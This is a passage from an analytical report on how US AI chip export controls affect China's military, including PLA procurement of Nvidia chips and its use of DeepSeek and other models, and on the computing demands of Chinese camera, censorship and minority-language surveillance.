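Most of the records show only that the PLA tried to acquire the chips, although the title of WireScreen's study says it "has been acquiring" them. Some show that a supplier agreed to deliver. The New York Times reported that none documents the final delivery, but John Costello, who wrote the study, told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

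Other evidence sometimes suggests that a supplier delivered the chips. The Wire China describes a company, Sitonholy, that won a contract in 2022 to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit. The procurement record doesn't show whether Sitonholy fulfilled the contract, but in 2024 the US Commerce Department put restrictions on the company because it had acquired American goods to support the PLA's modernisation.

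A simple count of tenders can also overstate demand, because it includes the same need twice when a tender fails and the buyer publishes it again. It can understate demand too, because the most sensitive buyers are the least likely to publish tenders.

WireScreen cites failed tenders as evidence that the controls have caused "friction". After the restrictions of 2022 and 2023, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a blacklisted military institute, failed to complete some purchases of American AI hardware and had to reissue the tenders in another form. Costello estimates that the PLA took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements and partly by using new intermediaries.

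This explanation is plausible, but tenders also fail because the budget is too low or too few companies bid. The evidence would be stronger if the institute's tenders had rarely failed before 2022, or if its tenders for unrestricted goods had continued to succeed afterwards. Even if the controls caused the failures, a one-year delay in buying a few servers is a much smaller effect than a lasting shortage.

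### Purchases by military universities

The best evidence of actual purchases comes from universities that do military research. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s in October 2026 and had also signed five contracts that year to rent Nvidia chips from Chinese companies. The university works on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001.

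Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025 and that Beihang University bought a workstation with four in March 2026.

The controls don't seem to have made small chip rentals expensive. Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school paid about 441,000 yuan for seven months' access to eight H200s, and signed a second contract on nearly the same terms. If the chips were available 24 hours a day, that is about 11 yuan, or $1.50, per chip-hour, which is no more than customers outside China typically pay. Buying, by contrast, cost the university 437,000 yuan per H200, as much as renting one for more than four years.

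A university's military links don't show that it used a particular chip for military work. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its two H200s for its management school, though other contracts covered adapting AI models and simulating fluid flow. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the American research group C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes obtained at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, but these purchases don't establish military use either. The paper's examples include a medical AI platform and the remote control of a container terminal.

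### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", because China had enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare". A spokesman also told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested.

The records suggest that the PLA sought more than a few dozen chips. If each of the 540 requests was for one eight-chip server, it sought about 4,300. Even if all of these were H100s, they would be less than 0.25 percent of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China. Nvidia is therefore probably right that China could meet the PLA's known needs with domestic chips.

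Its other arguments are weaker. A cluster of 100,000 chips is useful for training a frontier model, but the PLA can run a large open-weight model on sixteen. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and the 910C has sold out, so China doesn't have "millions to spare". The PLA can get enough chips only because it needs few and the government can put it ahead of civilian buyers.

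Even if domestic chips are sufficient, PLA units probably keep naming Nvidia's partly because of software. A laboratory whose programs use Nvidia's CUDA would have to rewrite and test them before it could use Huawei's chips, which may not be worthwhile for a six-month project. Habit may be another reason. Many of the records also date from years when Huawei's chips were scarcer and less capable.

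The PLA has started to switch to domestic technology, which many of the documents that McFaul and Bresnick read require. The New York Times cites an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, which found that the PLA had awarded contracts to companies that used Huawei's AI chips as a selling point. Blocking the PLA's purchases of Nvidia chips may therefore delay and inconvenience it now but have less effect later.

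Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, quotes a congressional commission that calls China's shortfall in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls". That shortfall is for the whole country, so the PLA could have all the chips it needs even while Chinese companies together remain far behind American ones.

### Civilian models in the PLA

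Chinese companies, not the government, develop the country's most capable AI models, and the PLA has asked for many of them by name. McFaul and Bresnick describe two of the four requests below. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the other two, citing a report by two US House committees.

| Date | Model | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A military office network |
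| March 2025 | DeepSeek | "Intelligent attack" on a cyber range, a practice network for hacking |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Servers for a command system |

The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. But the requests suggest that military units react quickly to civilian progress, since the one for the cyber range came only two months after DeepSeek released R1.

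McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's leading AI companies will also slow the PLA. This is a better argument for country-wide chip limits than the PLA's own purchases, which are small enough to slip through almost any controls. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips for months. Blacklisting individual suppliers would not achieve the same result, because there are so many of them. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that 1,560 organisations won the 2,857 AI-related contracts it studied, fewer than two each on average.

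The effect is limited, however. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, and chip shortages explain only part of that gap. Even if the limits caused all of it, they would have set the PLA's models back by only about seven months.

The PLA can also benefit directly from American models, and limiting chip manufacturing in China does not prevent this. DeepSeek-70B, which the PLA laboratory wanted to run on its sixteen H100s, is probably the model that DeepSeek built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

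CSET's earlier study *Silicon Twist* is more sceptical about restrictions in general. It finds that both a crackdown on military suppliers and a nationwide embargo on AI chips have potentially serious limitations and could harm American interests.

### Maven in the Iran war

The American armed forces depend on civilian AI as well. Their Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence on one map and helps officers choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The system reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time.

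That number also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were ready and how much intelligence the two countries had collected before the war, so it doesn't isolate what AI contributed. A fair test would compare it with what the same forces could have done using their older methods.

People also dispute AI's role in the war's worst known mistake, a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Dario Amodei says that a human makes the final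 decision and that he doesn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

A shortage of chips probably wouldn't keep another country from building a similar system. If the software processed 10 million tokens per target, running a model of R1's size for 1,000 targets a day would take about 43 H100s. Matching the satellites, aircraft and trained staff would be much harder. If outdated intelligence caused the strike on the school, more computing power alone would not have prevented it.

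### What a lag of months is worth

The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that an American lead of a few months in AI models is "effectively meaningless" to the military, because armed forces take years to adopt new technology. This is a serious objection to trying to slow the PLA by slowing Chinese AI companies. If a command system takes four years to build and approve, getting a model seven months earlier may not bring the system into service any sooner.

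The objection is weaker once the system exists, because swapping in a newer model can be quick. Its strength also depends on the task. Language models already translate and summarise well, so a slightly older one would do those jobs almost as well. In cyber operations, however, a newer model may be able to break into networks that its predecessor could not.

Chinese models can catch up quickly in this field. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American AI developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete cyber exploits without human help. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system. The developer rated the model's ability as comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

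An American developer has an interest in warning about a Chinese competitor, and the committee's chairman wants to restrict Chinese models. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also found Zhipu's model to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. IANS reports that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The House committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but the PLA wouldn't need one to use the model, since anyone can download it.

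During those five months, defenders with access to Mythos Preview could look for flaws and repair them before attackers had an equally capable open-weight model. If chip shortages stretched the next such gap to ten months, defenders would have twice as long. Slowing China's civilian AI companies would therefore probably set the PLA back most in cyber operations, provided that defenders use the extra time.

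## Surveillance systems

Recognising faces and vehicles takes so little computing power that limits on advanced chips can hardly prevent it. Having a language model describe what every camera sees takes roughly fifty times as much, so a chip shortage is more likely to restrict that. The United States put several of China's largest surveillance companies on its Entity List in 2019. Huawei designed most of their camera chips, and in 2020 the United States cut it off from foreign factories. The surveillance companies had to change suppliers, but there is no published evidence that the Chinese police watched people less as a result.

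### How the parts work

A camera's main chip compresses the video and often runs a small neural network. The Hi3516DV300, a common model from Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, is a 28 nm design rated at about 1 trillion simple operations a second. More capable camera chips use 14 or 12 nm processes.

Other cameras only send video to a server, which recognizes the faces. A network finds each face and turns it into a list of perhaps 512 numbers, which are similar for two pictures of the same person. The server then compares this list with stored ones. With 100 million stored faces, this takes about 100 billion FLOP, which an H100 can do in a ten-thousandth of a second. The stored lists fill about 100 gigabytes, so the server needs plenty of memory but not a fast chip.

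Databases join these sightings to other records, such as phone calls, train tickets and hotel bookings. Suppose the police collected 1,000 records a day on each of the roughly 26 million people in Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghur minority lives. Software that did 100,000 operations on each record would need to do 30 billion operations a second, which one ordinary server processor can manage. Storing and moving the records would take more machines, but no AI accelerators.

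Language models are the newest part. They can read messages and police reports, describe video in words and answer officers' questions.

### Computing power for 10,000 cameras

Suppose a city wants to recognise people and vehicles on 10,000 cameras. It checks five frames a second from each, and the networks need 30 billion FLOP per frame:

10,000 × 5 × 30 billion = 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At 30 percent utilisation an H100 delivers about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so five could process the video from the city's cameras. About 40 of Nvidia's V100s, which date from 2017 and use a 12 nm process, would also be enough. The cameras could also process the video themselves, since each one's share is about 15 percent of the Hi3516DV300's rating. Even at 25 frames a second and with networks five times as large, the city would need about 126 H100s.

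Suppose the city uses a language model with 7 billion parameters to describe the video, and each frame is encoded as 500 tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 7 trillion FLOP per frame. Processing one frame a second from each camera requires 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, or about 236 H100s, not counting the compute needed to generate the descriptions.

| Function | Process node that is good enough | H100s for 10,000 cameras |
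|---|---|---|
| Recording and compressing video | 28 nm or older | None |
| Recognising faces and vehicles | 28 nm in cameras, 12 nm in servers | 5 |
| Searching and joining records | 14 nm or older | None |
| Describing one frame a second in words | 7 nm or newer, with fast memory | 236 |

At $2 per chip-hour, recognition would cost about $9 per camera per year and description about $410. A rich city could afford either, and 236 H100s provide only 0.03 percent of the compute Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 production.

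The difference in compute between recognizing faces and describing footage matters more for a whole country. *Hardwired Repression*, a report for the research group C4ADS (Kondi, 2026), cites an estimate that China has 700 million facial recognition cameras. Running facial recognition on all of them would take about 350,000 H100s, a fifth of the compute that ChinaTalk counted inside China. Describing the footage from all of them would take more than 16 million H100s, about nine times ChinaTalk's count. Renting that many chips would cost roughly $290 billion a year, so the price might rule it out even if the United States lifted every restriction.

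### Using the large model sparingly

The police don't need a description of every frame, so a small network can discard the frames in which nothing happens and pass the rest to the language model. If it passes on 1 percent, the language model needs two or three H100s per 10,000 cameras instead of 236.

The camera maker Hikvision already sells systems like this. Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes small models in cameras working with larger ones in back-end systems. One camera zooms in on a suspected violation, and a back-end system reviews the picture to filter out false alarms. Hikvision also says it has halved the memory its large models need, and that its AcuSeek recorders can search billions of video records in seconds from a written query. Search tools of this kind typically turn each picture into a list of numbers once and compare that list with the query, as in a face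 search. This takes far less computing than writing descriptions.

A chip shortage would therefore make the police more selective about which video they analyze with large models. The filters that select this video use little computing power, but they can only pick out what their designers anticipated, so the police could still miss things.

So far, Chinese police seem to use language models mostly for handling data. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), examines "city brains", which combine a city's cameras, sensors and records. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district had at least 290,000 cameras in 2021. Hangzhou added DeepSeek's R1 to its city brain in February 2025, and many police bureaus announced similar steps that year. A bureau in Gansu province said its system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles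 to help deploy officers.

Ryan and colleagues consider these uses relatively early-stage, and the announcements don't show how well they work. The older functions were already effective. In 2020 a police newspaper described how Hangzhou's system matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, whom officers arrested within 17 minutes.

### Censorship and minority languages

Analysing text takes much less computing power than analysing video. Running a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion messages a day, at 50 tokens each, would take about 270 H100s at 30 percent utilisation. Monitoring an entire messaging service would therefore take about as much compute as describing the video from 10,000 cameras. Simple keyword filters can reduce this further by handling the obvious cases.

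Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of China's online censorship. It scans posts, flags likely violations and deletes banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship tools to smaller companies, which by law must police their own users. But the companies still hire people to catch satire, coded language and newly sensitive subjects. In a sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025, the most common pay for reviewers was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan ($420 to $840) a month. More chips alone would not remove the need for these reviewers, because they supply political judgement that the models lack.

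DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models also handle minority languages such as Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to the small market, since China has only about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, and they found that the state is paying for specialised models to monitor these languages. Adapting an existing model takes little computing power. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens would take one H100 about 12 days at 40 percent utilisation. Finding that much good Tibetan text is probably harder.

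These projects can also use Chinese chips. In September 2025 the Tibetan branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, issued a notice seeking a contractor to move a Tibetan language model to servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. The notice shows that the branch intended to switch, but not how well the model ran afterwards.

### American technology in Chinese surveillance

The best-known case is a computing centre in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. *China's Surveillance State Sucks Up Data* (Clark, 2020), a *New York Times* investigation, reported that chips from Intel and Nvidia had powered the centre since it opened in 2016. The Chinese company Sugon bought the chips and backed the centre. By 2018 its computers could connect to 10,000 video feeds and analyse 1,000 at once, according to company disclosures. Local officials said the centre would support a police surveillance project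 and could search 100 million photos in a second.

New chips, including V100s, made the centre's computer the 135th fastest in the world in November 2019. But on the assumptions above, four V100s could recognise people and vehicles on 1,000 feeds, so either the centre's software was much more demanding than assumed or surveillance used only part of the machine. Clark found no evidence that the chip sales broke any law. He also found that police in two Xinjiang counties, Yanqi and Qitai, had bought surveillance systems with lower-end Intel chips in 2019, so they evidently didn't need a supercomputer.

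*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies over 25 years. It drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails, confidential documents, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras until sanctions stopped them. The companies that replied said they had complied with export laws, and Nvidia said it does not work with the police in China.

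Much of what Kang describes is software and databases. In Xinjiang, police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined records about residents and marked some as suspicious. Its developer, Landasoft, had copied IBM's i2 police software, according to leaked emails. The platform flagged 24,412 people in a single week in 2017, and the authorities detained most of them. Engineers told the Associated Press that the authorities preferred Chinese hardware but found foreign software, including Oracle and Microsoft databases, irreplaceable. The system was also crude, and one software bug wrongly put hundreds of people in the high-risk category.

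This is strong evidence that American technology helped build Chinese surveillance, but only weak evidence that surveillance depends on advanced chips. The platform behind the mass detentions mostly sorted records, and a country limited to mature-node chips could do that too.

Kondi's most detailed example comes from Yanqi, one of the counties Clark mentioned. In October 2024 a vocational school there signed a contract worth 796,900 yuan ($113,000) for a system that tracks students' meals, movements and curfews. The system includes 15 Hikvision terminals that can each match a face against 50,000 others in under 0.2 seconds. It also includes ten desktop computers with Nvidia's RTX 4060 Ti, a graphics card for video games. Running at 30 percent of its rated 32-bit speed, each card could do the recognition in the earlier example for about 44 cameras. The cards are below the export thresholds,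 so the school did not need smuggled chips or a Chinese substitute.

Kondi reviewed about 420,000 approved projects in Xinjiang for mentions of data centres, but warns against drawing general conclusions from individual cases. The report also cites a Bloomberg analysis of plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai. If all the chips were H100s, they could generate descriptions of video from almost 5 million cameras. However, these were only plans, and the data centres could serve commercial customers instead of surveillance.

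### The companies listed in 2019

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added police authorities in Xinjiang and eight technology companies to the Entity List. The companies included Hikvision and Dahua, the world's two largest makers of surveillance equipment, and SenseTime, which develops recognition software. *US Considers Sanctions Against Hikvision and Dahua*, an article in the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, put the two camera makers' government contracts in Xinjiang at more than $1.2 billion.

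Hikvision prepared for the listing by stockpiling components. Dai's *Chinese surveillance giant Hikvision stockpiles crucial parts* reports that its stocks had risen by 90 percent in six months. The company told investors that it needed time to change suppliers. TechNode's *US sanctions to not have long term impact, says Hikvision executives* (2019) reports that Hikvision called its reliance on American chips "relatively low" because it bought most of its chips from domestic suppliers such as HiSilicon. It still relied heavily on some American optical parts.

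Hikvision's sales kept growing. The table combines figures from Hikvision (2021) and the 2025 annual report. The 2019 figures are calculated from the growth rates for 2020.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 57.7 | 12.4 |
| 2020 | 63.5 | 13.4 |
| 2023 | 89.3 | 14.1 |
| 2024 | 92.5 | 12.0 |
| 2025 | 92.5 | 14.2 |

Hikvision's profit grew a little more slowly than its revenue in 2020, which could reflect more expensive components or the pandemic. Revenue stopped growing in 2025. According to Hikvision (2026), the main business abroad and newer lines such as robots and car sensors brought in 57 percent of revenue that year, leaving 43 percent for the main business in China. A chip shortage probably doesn't explain the weak sales in China, because Hikvision had enough chips to expand abroad. Its gross margin rose about four percentage points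 to 49 percent in the first quarter of 2026, so expensive components weren't hurting it either.

Dahua responded similarly, developing backup solutions and finding more varied suppliers, according to its *2020 Annual Report* (2021). The trade article *U.S. blacklists more Chinese companies as tensions escalate* gives Dahua's revenue growth as 10.5 percent in a December 2020 ranking. That figure probably covers 2019, when the listing was in force for less than three months, so it is weak evidence of the listing's effect.

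SenseTime did worse. Its accounts show revenue rising from 3.4 billion yuan in 2020 to 4.7 billion in 2021, then falling to 3.8 billion in 2022 as sales to cities dropped sharply. The company blamed the pandemic, and American investment restrictions had also disrupted its share offering in late 2021, so the decline can't be attributed to chip restrictions alone.

These companies still used some American chips after they were listed. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) found Nvidia hardware in Hikvision systems almost four years after the listing. Kang reports that the flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, but that Nvidia and Intel chips remained critical to Chinese policing systems in 2025.

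### The loss of Huawei's camera chips

The 2020 restrictions on Huawei hit the camera industry harder, because they cut off HiSilicon, the domestic supplier Hikvision had been counting on. Huang writes in *Opportunities explode in AI SoC for security equipment and devices*, an article for the Chinese chip publication JW Insights, that HiSilicon once supplied 70 percent of the chips in network cameras and 90 percent of those in video recorders. By the end of 2020, after TSMC had stopped producing its chips, HiSilicon's share of network camera chips had fallen to about 30 percent.

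Other Chinese designers took over much of the market. At the end of 2020, SigmaStar had 25 percent, Fullhan 17 percent and Ingenic 12 percent. Huang lists several direct replacements for the Hi3516DV300 but few for HiSilicon's best chips, and says Chinese suppliers couldn't meet demand in 2021. Huawei's troubles and a worldwide chip shortage both contributed to the shortfall. The new suppliers weren't on the Entity List and could still order from foreign factories, so their success doesn't prove that Chinese factories could have filled the gap alone.

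Camera makers can change chips fairly quickly. When the South Korean company Hanwha decided to drop HiSilicon in 2019, a quarter of its network cameras used HiSilicon chips. Honovich (2019) reports in *Hanwha is Dropping Huawei Hisilicon from All Their Products* that Hanwha planned to move 97 percent of those models to other chips within about half a year. HiSilicon later returned to the market, and Reuters reported in September 2023 that it had begun shipping Chinese-made surveillance chips to camera manufacturers.

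The cut-off therefore caused a shortage, mainly of the more capable camera chips, but substitutes and new production seem to have eased it within a few years.

### No measured fall in surveillance

No published study appears to have measured a fall in Chinese surveillance caused by chip restrictions. The number of cameras has risen. Huang cites an estimate of one camera for every 4.1 people in China in 2019, and Kang cites analysts who estimated one for every two people in 2025. The estimates may count different things, but together they suggest that the number of cameras roughly doubled in the six years after the listings.

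Chip limits could have reduced the quality of surveillance without reducing the number of cameras. Police may have had to accept less accurate recognition, analyse fewer feeds at once or wait longer for new systems, but they rarely publish figures that would show this. Researchers can't infer this effect from changes in repression either. China wound down its most visible internment camps in Xinjiang around 2019 and 2020, just as the listings took effect, but Kondi attributes this to a shift towards less conspicuous forms of coercion, including forced labour.

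The police could still trace people three years after the listings. When protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across China in late 2022, Ryan and colleagues report, the authorities identified even protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with the police, then visited them at home to warn them.
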